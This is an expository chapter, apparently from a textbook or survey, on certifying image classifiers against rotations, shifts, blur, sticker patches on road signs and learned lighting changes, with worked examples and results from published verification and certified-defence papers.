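The manipulation set Δ now contains changes that can happen to a real picture, and the region contains only the images they produce. A change can have one parameter, such as the angle of a rotation, or several, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a change by its parameters instead of its pixels. A norm ball is then the special case with one parameter per pixel.

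### Brightness between the pixels

A rotation usually moves the centre of a pixel to a place between the pixels of the new image. Programs therefore start with each pixel of the new image and find the place in the old image that the rotation would carry there. They then estimate the brightness at that place from the pixels around it, which is called interpolation.

The most common method, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four pixels surrounding a point. A pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from the point gets the weight (1 − a)(1 − b). If the point is 0.3 pixels to the right of a white pixel and 0.3 pixels below it, the white pixel's weight is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the other three pixels are black, the new pixel has a brightness of 0.49.

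Mohapatra and colleagues use weights that depend on the straight-line distance, which gives about 0.54 in the same case. Some papers fill the corners that a rotation leaves empty with black, while others extend the edge of the picture. "All rotations up to 10°" can therefore mean slightly different sets of images in two papers, and a proof for one set does not cover the other.

For example, if a row of three pixels, (0, 1, 0), shifts right by t pixels, where t is between 0 and 1, the white pixel's brightness splits between the second and third pixels, giving (0, 1 − t, t). The region of all such shifts is the line segment from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). Its far end is at an L∞ distance of 1 from the original, so an L∞ ball around the original must have a radius of at least 1 to contain the segment, and a ball that large also contains every other row with pixel values between 0 and 1.

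Giving each pixel its own interval helps only a little. The first pixel stays at 0, while the second and third can each take any value from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues' definition also gives this box for a one-pixel shift. The box contains the blank row (0, 0, 0), which no shift produces.

Suppose a classifier reports a line whenever the total brightness is above 0.5. It is right for every shift, because the total is always 1. A verifier that uses only the intervals cannot prove this, because they also allow a blank row, whose total is 0. Adding the constraint that the last two pixels sum to 1 excludes the blank row and every other point outside the segment, and the proof is then immediate.

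### How much rotations and shifts lower accuracy

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested rotations of up to 30° in either direction combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 pixels for ImageNet). For each test image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, and counted the network as correct only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

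| Images | Unmodified | One random change | All 775 changes | All 775 changes, after training against L∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | not tested |

Training against L∞ attacks gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10 and made the MNIST network much worse. Robustness in a pixel norm ball is evidently a different property from robustness to rotation.

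The errors persist when no part of the picture leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that rotating or shifting them cut nothing off, and trained networks on these versions. Accuracy over all the rotations and shifts was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Better training helped considerably. At each step, Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random transformations of a training image and trained on the one the network handled worst. They also had the trained network classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and took the most common answer. Together, the two methods raised the accuracy over all the changes to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

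### Why a grid of angles is not a proof

The figures for all 775 changes are upper limits, because the tested angles were 2° apart and the network's answer can change between them, as it can between DLV's steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles at which a network failed did not form one continuous range. Following the gradient towards a failure worked less well than testing the grid, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 62.7%, compared with 2.8% for the grid.

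A classifier can also fail between the tested shifts of the three-pixel row. Suppose it reports a line only if the brightest pixel is above 0.55. It passes at shifts of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, where the brightest pixel is at least ⅔. But it fails at shifts between 0.45 and 0.55, where the line is spread almost evenly over two pixels.

Mohapatra and colleagues give the example of testing a network at a million angles between 0° and 90°. The network could pass at 30° and 30.00009° and still fail at an angle between them. Ruling out such a failure requires something like Wu and colleagues' Lipschitz constant.

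If a manipulation can produce only finitely many images, testing them all amounts to a proof. Mohapatra and colleagues handle shifts by whole pixels this way, in about a second. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does the same for filters that replace each pixel by, for example, the average or median of a square around it. The square's side must be a whole number of pixels, so a 28-pixel-wide image of a digit allows only 27 sizes, from 2 to 28.

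### Straight lines around each pixel

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a method that covers all the angles in between. For each pixel, DeepG computes two linear functions of the angle, one never above the pixel's brightness and one never below it. All these functions depend on the same angle, so they preserve much of the connection between pixels that separate intervals lose. For the shifted row, the lines 1 − t and t describe the region exactly.

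Balunović and colleagues work through the lower line for one pixel of an MNIST digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45°):

1. DeepG computes the pixel's brightness at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program then finds the line that is closest to these values on average without going above any of them, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
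2. This line can be too high at other angles. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, although no pixel can be brighter than 1. DeepG computes a limit on how fast the error can change with the angle, and uses it to bound the error over whole intervals. It keeps splitting the interval with the highest bound until the result is within a chosen tolerance of the true maximum. Here the bound is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02.
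3. DeepG lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, holds at every angle in the range.

The second step uses the same idea as Wu and colleagues' grid, but takes far less work because only the angle varies, instead of hundreds of pixels. An ordinary verifier then uses the lines to check the network. The lines still allow some images that no rotation produces, so the verifier may fail to prove a true claim.

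Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval bounds on the pixels, using the same verifier for the network. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that each method certified:

| Images | Permitted changes | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | shifts up to 2 pixels along each axis | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | rotation up to 5°, scaling up to 5%, and small changes in brightness and contrast | 0% | 34.0% |
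| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |

These networks had been trained on transformed images and against pixel noise. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, DeepG certified only 12% of images against shifts of up to 2 pixels. Testing 100 random shifts per image found a misclassification for 52% of the remaining images, so no sound verifier could have certified those.

### Transformations as extra layers

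Mohapatra and colleagues' tool, Semantify-NN, writes the transformation itself as layers of a network and places them in front of the classifier. Changing a pixel x by a brightness b and a contrast c, and then limiting the result to values from 0 to 1, takes two ReLUs:

ReLU((1 + c)·x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + b − 1).

The enlarged network has b and c as its inputs, so an existing verifier can check the claim over a two-dimensional box. This makes a large difference for simple changes. For one CIFAR-10 network, Semantify-NN certified lightness changes of 0.244 on average, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A search found misclassifications at an average change of 0.263, which is close to the certified value. With a separate interval for each pixel, the same kind of verifier certified only 0.0004.

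Rotation is much harder to handle this way. An old pixel has no influence on a given new pixel at most angles, but its influence rises and falls steeply within a small range, and straight lines fit such a function badly. Without splitting the range of angles, Semantify-NN certified an average of only 0.006° for a CIFAR-10 network. When it divided the range into intervals of 0.5°, each with 100 smaller parts, the average rose to 14.81°. A grid search found misclassifications at an average of 37.53°, which left a wide range of angles undecided. For a simple MNIST network, the certified and grid-search averages were much closer, at 46.24° and 51.42°.

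Balunović and colleagues also tested the layer-by-layer approach, using linear bounds for each operation in the formula. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this approach certified 14% of images, while DeepG certified 90%. Bounding each operation separately adds some error at every step, which DeepG avoids by bounding the whole formula at once.

### Dividing the range

Even with perfect bounds on each pixel, a verifier may have to split the range. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images.

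Suppose the row (1, 0, 0) can shift to the right by up to 2 pixels. The average of the first and last positions is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has two faint lines instead of one. If two lines are a different class from one line, then a single pass over the whole range cannot certify a network that classifies all these rows correctly. Splitting the range at a shift of 1 avoids this, because each half is a straight segment that does not contain the average.

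The proof then has to succeed for every part, because the claim that matters covers the whole range. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divides rotations of up to 40° in either direction into 200 parts for each MNIST digit. The verifier succeeded on 82.1% of the parts, but it verified the whole range for only 15% of the digits.

Newer tools handle many more parts. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces DeepG's single lines with bounds made of several pieces, which fit a curve more closely. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single lines but computes them with fixed formulas that a GPU can apply to all pixels at once.

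For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, Cohen and colleagues' tool, Super-DeepG, certified 98% of the test images, including every image the network classified correctly. It did this by splitting the range into 1° parts, and took 0.40 seconds per image. DeepG certified the same share in 211 seconds per image, though it ran on an ordinary processor. With 6° parts, the piecewise method certified 91% of the images and Super-DeepG 86%, but the piecewise method took 28 seconds per image, according to its own published figures. Many small parts with simple bounds currently seem to work better than a few large parts with elaborate bounds.

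Simple bounds can also fail to certify many safe images. FGV, a very fast tool based on intervals, certified 23% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, while Super-DeepG certified 65% on the same network. Dividing the range of rotations more finely did not help FGV. On a Tiny ImageNet network without special training for rotations, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°.

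### How far a picture can turn

Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits of 30° and 10% to keep the changed images visually similar to the originals. Cohen and colleagues used earlier papers' test protocols so that readers could compare the results. A range can therefore become customary without anyone measuring where the true class changes, as with the standard radii for norm balls.

A range of 30° is probably safe for most digits, but a much larger one is not. A 6 turned by 180° is a 9, so a certificate that the network classifies the image as a 6 at every angle would also prove that it misclassifies some nines. A round 0 is still a 0 at any angle. On German roads, an arrow pointing diagonally down to the right means "keep right", and a quarter turn makes it "keep left". The safe range for that sign must end before 45°, where the arrow points straight down, but a sign with no arrow may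 have a wider one.

A single range for a whole dataset therefore has to suit its most sensitive image. Choosing a range for each image or class takes more human work, but it is practical for rotation, since someone can look at a digit at every whole degree from −30° to 30° in a minute or two. This is good evidence of how people read the digit at the angles in between, because their reading is unlikely to change and change back between neighbouring angles. The same check on a network would not prove that its classification stays the same between the tested angles.

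Looking at every picture becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. With 61 settings for each of four parameters, there are almost 14 million pictures. Limits that are safe for each parameter alone may also not be safe in combination. For example, a 7 that is only just recognisable after a rotation may become unrecognisable if it is also sheared.

The intended use can sometimes determine the limits. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that detect runways from landing aircraft, and for these the range of bank angles during an approach would be a natural choice. So far they have run experiments on the standard image collections, and they plan to extend the method from classification to detection next.

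### Blur and camera shake

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. A small table of weights, called a kernel, specifies the mixture, and applying it to every pixel is called convolution. A simple 3 × 3 blur gives all nine pixels a weight of 1/9. A kernel for camera shake gives weight only to the pixels along a line. The weights usually sum to 1, so the picture keeps its brightness.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, introduce a blur strength z that runs from 0 for the original picture to 1 for the full blur. For diagonal shake over three pixels, the centre has weight 1 − 2z/3 and its two diagonal neighbours have weight z/3 each. Every pixel of the blurred image is then a linear function of z, so one extra layer represents the blur exactly, without the sampling and correction that DeepG needs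 for rotation.

Spreading the row (0, 1, 0) over three pixels gives (z/3, 1 − 2z/3, z/3), which is again a line segment. An earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, tries to cover all kernels of a given size with weights between 0 and 1 by letting each pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. For this row, every pixel can then take any value from 0 to 1, so the region contains every possible row. Brückner and Lomuscio report that this method verified no robustness claims on the networks they tested, while theirs verified most claims for small kernels and weak blur.

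However, the segment leaves out some realistic blurs. A camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter streak, but z = ½ produces a fainter streak of the full length. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* that kernels for shake at 0° and 45° do not cover shake at 30°. Their tool, VeriDou, lets each weight in the kernel vary separately and can also add noise to each pixel.

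With this larger region, they found adversarial examples for 65% to 99% of the claims, depending on the network. In the supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, one verifier proved 156 to 185 claims per shake angle with fixed kernels, but only 53 to 126 with the larger region and pixel noise.

The new failures are consistent with the old certificates, which cover a smaller region. It is unclear how many of the failures involve realistic blur. In Duong and colleagues' example of shake between 0° and 45°, eleven weights can each go up to 1/5, and they need not sum to 1. With all eleven at their maximum, the picture is more than twice as bright. For their main comparison, Duong and colleagues counted only adversarial examples that were close to the original according to a learned similarity score. This excludes the most distorted pictures, but such a score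 can also be wrong about the true class.

The strength z also has no physical unit. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, illustrate their verifier with a picture of a red traffic light whose blur runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is "maximum blur". Someone still has to decide how much blur 1 represents and whether the light is recognisable at that level.

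### A blur range from the sensor's maker

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, have a better source for the range. They verify a network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. From far away, a new fire covers less than one pixel, and the sensor's optics spread its light over a block of 5 × 5 pixels. The resulting pattern depends on the fire's position within the pixel and on a blur parameter σ, which varies between sensors because of manufacturing tolerances. The manufacturer supplies the formula for this pattern, and laboratory measurements confirm that its error is negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

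The region has four parameters: two for the fire's position within the pixel, one for σ and one for the fire's intensity. The network's score must stay above the alarm threshold for every combination of their values. Refaeli and colleagues insert a simulated fire into a recorded background that contains none, so they know that "fire" is the right answer at every setting. The true class depends on what is on the ground, whether or not a person would still recognise the fire in the image.

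The lower limit on intensity has a weaker justification. Refaeli and colleagues set it at a level where the network had already performed satisfactorily in random tests. Real fires can be fainter than this, but the region excludes them.

The manufacturer's formula is also too complicated for current verifiers, so Refaeli and colleagues train a second network to approximate it and place that network in front of the detector. A proof about the combined network applies to the real sensor only if the approximation is accurate enough.

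They also checked a simpler claim, that making a fire more intense never lowers the score below its starting value. This claim has one parameter and needs only a linear layer, and the verifiers settled every case in under five minutes. The blur claims were substantially harder, even though they have only four parameters.

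## Patches on road signs and what an attacker can do

A vandal who knows the classifier can look for the sticker that does the most harm, whereas dirt lands on a road sign at random. In a threat model, security researchers specify what such an attacker wants, knows and can change. A precise threat model also defines a region, the set of all inputs the attacker can make from the original. A common threat model for image classifiers is the patch, in which the attacker can repaint only one small block of the picture.

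### Stickers on a stop sign

DLV changed traffic signs only in image files. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had white-box access, meaning they knew every weight of the networks they attacked. Their algorithm searched for a single pattern in printable colours that would work from many distances and angles.

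Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign with stickers on it from 15 positions up to 40 feet away. A classifier for American signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a video shot from an approaching car. For a classifier trained mainly on German signs, the stickers worked in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames. The researchers cropped the pictures around the sign by hand, but a car would first have to find the sign in the whole scene.

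Commercial cars have proved harder to fool. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models with stickers meant to hide signs from them. They designed the stickers using public networks because manufacturers keep their own networks secret. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, although an attack could work every time against a particular function.

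One likely reason is that many cars store a sign in memory once they recognise it and keep it there until they have passed it, so a sticker has to hide the sign in every frame where the camera could recognise it. If a sticker works in 85% of frames and the frames are independent, it works in ten frames in a row only about 20% of the time. A car can therefore still recognise a sign even if a sticker fools its classifier in most frames.

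### A region made of 784 boxes

Suppose the picture is 32 × 32 pixels and the patch is 5 × 5. The attacker can give the 25 pixels in the block any values between 0 and 1. The patch region is

η(x) = { y : y equals x everywhere outside some 5 × 5 block }.

For one position of the block, the region is a box in which 25 pixels vary over their full range and the rest stay fixed. The block fits in 32 − 5 + 1 = 28 places along each side, so the full region is a union of 28² = 784 boxes. The L0 ball of radius 25, whose 25 pixels can be anywhere in the picture, is a union of about 10⁵⁰ boxes.

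A verifier has to handle the 784 boxes separately. Every pixel lies in at least one block, so a single box that enclosed them all would contain every possible picture.

In the two-pixel network, a one-pixel patch can cover either pixel. At (0.6, 0.4), no value of the second pixel changes the answer from A, but darkening the first pixel below about 0.467 changes it to B. The network is therefore unsafe against one-pixel patches, because a safe network has to withstand the patch in every position.

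Real stickers may not fit this region. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two horizontal bars covered about 19% of a speed limit sign. A 5 × 5 patch covers only 2.4% of a 32 × 32 picture, and a single block would have to be large enough to cover both bars and the gap between them. In the test, ordinary networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and networks trained with the paper's new method did so in 12.

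### Checking one position at a time

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, presented the first defence against patches that came with a proof. They found that existing defences failed once the attacker knew about them and planned for them. One such defence smooths areas where brightness changes sharply. With it, a network classified 78% of ImageNet pictures correctly under an ordinary patch attack, but only 14% when the attack took the smoothing into account.

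The verifier applies interval bounds to each box separately and keeps the worst margin. If that margin is positive, no patch at any position can change the answer. Training on every position would be slow, so the largest networks were trained on only a few positions at each step. Certification still checked every position.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) certified 91.6% of MNIST test images against 2 × 2 patches and 62.0% against 5 × 5 patches. On CIFAR-10, its best network against 5 × 5 patches classified 47.8% of unmodified images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 30.3%. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) used a network designed for certification against patches. For the same dataset and patch size, it reported 86% accuracy on unmodified images and 60% certified accuracy.

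### Making the position part of the problem

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, search for the worst position and the worst change together. They divide the pixels into fixed groups of four. The attacker chooses k groups and can change each group by at most ε in the L2 norm. The verifier calculates how far one given wrong class can outscore the right one, and the proof succeeds if the wrong class can never score higher.

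This is hard because each neuron can be on or off and the attacker can choose any group. For the neurons, Nakagawa and colleagues use a known method called semidefinite relaxation. If z is the sum that enters a neuron, its activation y equals ReLU(z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0.

The last condition forces y to be either 0 or z, but it multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem hard to solve. The relaxation replaces each product with a new unknown and arranges all the products in a matrix. The entries no longer have to be true products, but the matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, a property that any matrix of true products has. Standard solvers can handle this version. It is sound, but it is not complete because it allows some combinations of values that no picture produces.

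They then replace the choice of groups with a limit on the total change. The L2 changes of all the groups, added together, may not exceed kε. This is the Group-Lasso relaxation, and they compare it with two simpler ones. The difference is easy to see in the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.4), with each pixel as its own group, k = 1 and ε = 0.1:

| Region | Allowed changes | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
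| Original | one pixel changes by up to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Group-Lasso | the two changes add up to at most 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2 norm | the straight-line distance is at most 0.1 | 0.084 |
| All groups | both pixels change by up to 0.1 | 0 |

The Group-Lasso region is larger than the original, but here it gives the same lowest margin. If every group can change, the margin falls to 0 and the proof fails.

Nakagawa and colleagues measured the time savings on MNIST digits shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. For a network with 40 hidden neurons, the version that keeps the exact choice of groups took 116 seconds, while Group-Lasso took 0.08. In a similar test, Group-Lasso's bound was on average only 0.34% higher than the one with the exact choice. They then checked 100 full-size digits per network:

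| Hidden layers | Training | ε | Group-Lasso | Best older verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | ordinary | 0.02 | 86% | 80% |
| 2 layers of 20 neurons | against attacks | 0.10 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | ordinary | 0.02 | 69% | 84% |
| 3 layers of 100 neurons | against attacks | 0.30 | 69% | 4% |

The older verifiers work with norm balls, which allow changes across the whole picture, so their lower figures are partly due to the larger region they have to check. On the larger network with ordinary training, the older verifiers still proved more.

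The 91% does not mean that a sticker would fail on 91% of digits. Turning four black pixels white is an L2 change of 2, while the largest ε tested was 0.3. The groups do not overlap, so with k = 1 the region leaves out any patch that spans two groups. Each proof also rules out only one wrong class. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that fixed groups may not match real patches, and that they tested only small, fully connected networks.

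They justify the method by saying that the work of checking positions separately grows exponentially with the number of possible locations. For one patch it grows only linearly, because there is one box per position, and Chiang and colleagues could check them all. But two 5 × 5 patches have about 307,000 pairs of positions, so a method that does not list them could be very useful.

### Covering the patch

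PatchCleanser, a defence that works with any classifier, covers parts of the picture with masks and compares the classifier's answers, without analysing neurons. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied it to German signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). For 5 × 5 patches on a 32 × 32 picture, they used 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, arranged so that any patch fits inside at least one mask.

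To certify a clean picture, they run the classifier with every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in total. If all 666 answers are correct, no patch can change the final answer. Suppose an attacker adds a patch:

1. One of the masks covers it completely. The rest of the picture is unchanged, so the classifier gives the right answer, and continues to do so whichever second mask the defence adds.
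2. A mask that leaves the patch visible may lead to a wrong answer. But adding the mask that covers the patch brings back the right one.
3. The defence accepts an answer that differs from the majority only if it stays the same under every second mask. The right answer passes this test and a wrong one cannot.

So 666 runs of the classifier are enough to prove a claim about infinitely many pictures. But with ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8% of 2,000 test images. Masks over the centre of a speed limit sign hide its digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the smaller of their two networks, they could not certify any of the 651 speed limit signs. Training on masked pictures raised the best certified accuracy to 60.0%.

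The digits also make it harder to decide whether the region is label-preserving. A patch might make a 30 look like an 80. That changes the true class if we define it as the number people see, but not if we define it as the speed limit on that road. The second definition resembles the one in veriFIRE, where the right answer depended on what was on the ground. It seems better for a car, but it may require the classifier to recover a number that is no longer visible.

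If an attacker can repaint one 5 × 5 block, there are pairs of signs that no classifier can both classify correctly and be robust on. Suppose two photographs are identical except that one shows 30 and the other 80, and the first digit fits inside two 5 × 5 blocks, one above the other. Repainting the top half of the 3 as the top half of an 8 produces the same picture as repainting the bottom half of the 8 as the bottom half of a 3. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so the label must differ from the correct one for at least one of the original photographs.

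### What attackers are free to do

A vandal does not have to use a single small sticker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that researchers should start from what real attackers can do. They distinguish five action spaces, which are sets of inputs an attacker may submit:

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
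|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with changes that nobody can detect | they found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine to a person | a disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards are watching |
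| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content | spam that still delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and can change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues call these the standard rules. The action space closest to them is the indistinguishable perturbation, but Gilmer and colleagues found no real case of it. Norm balls also represent indistinguishable changes badly, because they leave out small shifts of the image that are hard to notice.

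Altered stop signs are perhaps the most common justification for the standard rules, but someone who wants cars to crash at a junction doesn't need to alter the sign subtly. They can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over, all of which are easier than computing a sticker that fools the classifier. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to be safe when a stop sign is missing.

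An attacker can simply wait for an unmodified image that the network misclassifies. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that lower accuracy on unmodified images, as certified training does, make this attack easier.

They also tested an MNIST network that nobody had managed to break within its L∞ radius of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, they could fool it on every digit. Drawing a random line across the picture usually worked within about six attempts.

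This is a convincing case against presenting small norm balls as protection from attackers. Patch regions represent attackers better because an attacker can put a sticker on a sign, but the threat model does not determine the size of the patch. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), another defence based on masks, assumes that the defender knows the patch's dimensions. Its tests used patches covering 1% to 3% of ImageNet pictures because earlier papers had used similar sizes.

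### When failure under weak rules matters

The usual defence of simple rules is that they make results comparable. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped introduce norm balls as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. In a footnote to the 2018 paper, he maintains that work on small changes is useful basic research if it reveals how networks function.

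Simple rules may also reveal failures that matter under harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues themselves note that a stronger attacker "can always mimic a weaker one". A network that fails against the weaker attacker must then fail against the stronger one too. This holds if

η_weak(x) ⊆ η_strong(x),

because any adversarial example in the smaller region is also in the larger one. A proof carries over in the other direction, from the larger region to the smaller.

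An attacker who uploads image files and can make any change that preserves the content can also make changes too small to see, and so can exploit a failure in a tiny norm ball. A vandal with stickers cannot adjust every pixel by one grey level, so the same failure may be of no use to them.

Generally, neither an L∞ ball nor a patch region contains the other. At (0.6, 0.4), the two-pixel network is safe for every L∞ radius below 0.1, but a one-pixel patch can change its answer. The network is safe there against a patch restricted to the second pixel, but unsafe at an L∞ radius of 0.15.

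Chiang and colleagues took networks trained on 5 × 5 square patches and tested them on lines of 25 pixels. Such a line does not fit inside the square, so a certificate for squares does not cover it. Certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines on MNIST, but only from 30.3% to 29.0% on CIFAR-10. Robustness can therefore carry over to a region that is not nested in the original one, but this has to be checked for each new region.

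The implication also applies to only one network at a time. It does not help in choosing between two, because the one that does better under weak rules may do worse under strong ones, as happened with the modified digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Goodfellow suggests choosing according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed threat model appeared at least 7.1% of the time.

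### Why a certificate is not yet security

Researchers usually certify test images they know are clean, but a deployed classifier receives pictures someone may have altered. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that an altered picture can also receive a certificate, because a certificate requires only that the classifier's answer stay constant around the picture, not that the answer be correct. The paper calls this problem "detection without distinction", since the certificate does not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones.

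Suppose an attacker darkens the first pixel of the two-pixel network's input (0.6, 0.4) to 0.1. The network's answer changes from A to B, and it stays B within any L∞ radius below 0.25 of the new picture (0.1, 0.4). The clean picture's safe radius was only 0.1, so anyone who took a large radius as a sign of safety would trust the attacked picture more.

Cullen and colleagues also prove that a certificate in one norm may give little protection in another. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, an L2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees safety against L∞ changes only up to about 0.018, or less than five grey levels. It does not cover changing a single pixel from black to white, an L2 distance of 1.73.

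They warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would not stop an attacker with white-box access, who can compute them independently.

They also answer the objection that an incomplete guarantee is still better than none. They agree, but expect people to mistake it for complete protection and neglect other precautions. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees.

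Much of the problem disappears if the region contains every picture the attacker can produce. Repainting the same block can undo a patch, so the clean picture always lies in the altered picture's patch region. If a verifier proves that the answer is constant over that region, the clean picture must get the same answer as the altered one. In the two-pixel example, the one-pixel patch region around the altered picture (0.1, 0.4) contains the clean picture, which the network classifies as A, so the altered picture cannot receive a patch certificate.

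In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this argument to certify pictures after deployment, crediting it to a 2023 paper by Yatsura and colleagues. They prove that defences like PatchCleanser cannot certify a picture whose patch fools the underlying classifier. Covering the patch restores the right answer, which disagrees with the answer for the uncovered picture, so the test for a certificate fails.

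MRCert uses up to four masks at once, because adding a patch to an already patched picture can make it differ from the clean one by two patches. On ImageNet, it had a certified accuracy of 35.1% for attacked pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, while the earlier defence PatchCURE could certify none. The guarantee assumes that every input is either clean or a clean picture with one patch of at most the stated size, so it does not cover a picture with a larger sticker.

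## Lighting and image corruptions learned from recorded pairs

Moving a lamp across a room changes nearly every pixel in a photograph of the room. The size of each change depends on shapes and materials that the photograph records only partly, so the change has no usable formula, unlike a rotation. A second photograph, taken with the lamp in its new place, can record the change instead.

Wong and Kolter (2020) turn such photographs into regions in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*. They collect pairs, each made up of an original image x and a changed version x̃. With these pairs they train a generator g, a neural network that takes an image and a list of numbers z (the latent code) and draws a changed version of the image. The code determines the change, so one code might produce light from the left and another a darker room. The region contains everything the generator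 can draw from x with codes up to a given size:

η(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The region is an L2 ball of codes instead of pixels. Each code acts as a manipulation, so the manipulation set Δ is learned from examples instead of described by hand.

### How the generator learns

A pair shows what changed, but it does not come with a code. Training therefore has to find suitable codes as well as a network that can use them. Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks:

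- The encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a bell curve for each number in the code, with a mean and a spread.
- The prior network does the same from the original image alone. Its bell curves cover the codes that are plausible for this image when nobody knows what changed.
- The decoder takes the original image and a code and draws the changed image. This is the generator g.

Each training step picks a random code from the encoder's bell curves, draws an image with it, and adjusts all three networks to reduce

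½·‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² + KL(encoder's curves, prior's curves).

The first term is small if the drawn image matches the recorded one. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation and means d standard deviations apart, the divergence is d²/2. Without the KL term, the encoder could put the codes anywhere, and a ball of codes might contain none of the recorded changes. After training, Wong and Kolter centre the ball on the prior's mean for x and measure distance in the prior's standard deviations.

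Suppose someone records pairs of two-pixel pictures under lamps that brighten or darken both pixels equally, and training produces the generator g(z, x) = (x₁ + 0.1z, x₂ + 0.1z). At x = (0.6, 0.4), the two-pixel network classifies the generated picture as A whenever z > −2, so the network is safe there for any latent radius below 2. A deep enough shadow on the first pixel alone would change the class to B, but the recorded pairs contained no such shadow and the generator cannot produce one, so the certificate does not cover it.

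### Two tests of a learned region

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a good region should have, and measure both on pairs that they kept out of training.

A region has the necessary subset property for a pair, with error δ, if it contains an image within δ of the recorded image x̃. A region without this property leaves out changes that really happen. To measure the error, one searches the ball for the code whose image is closest to x̃.

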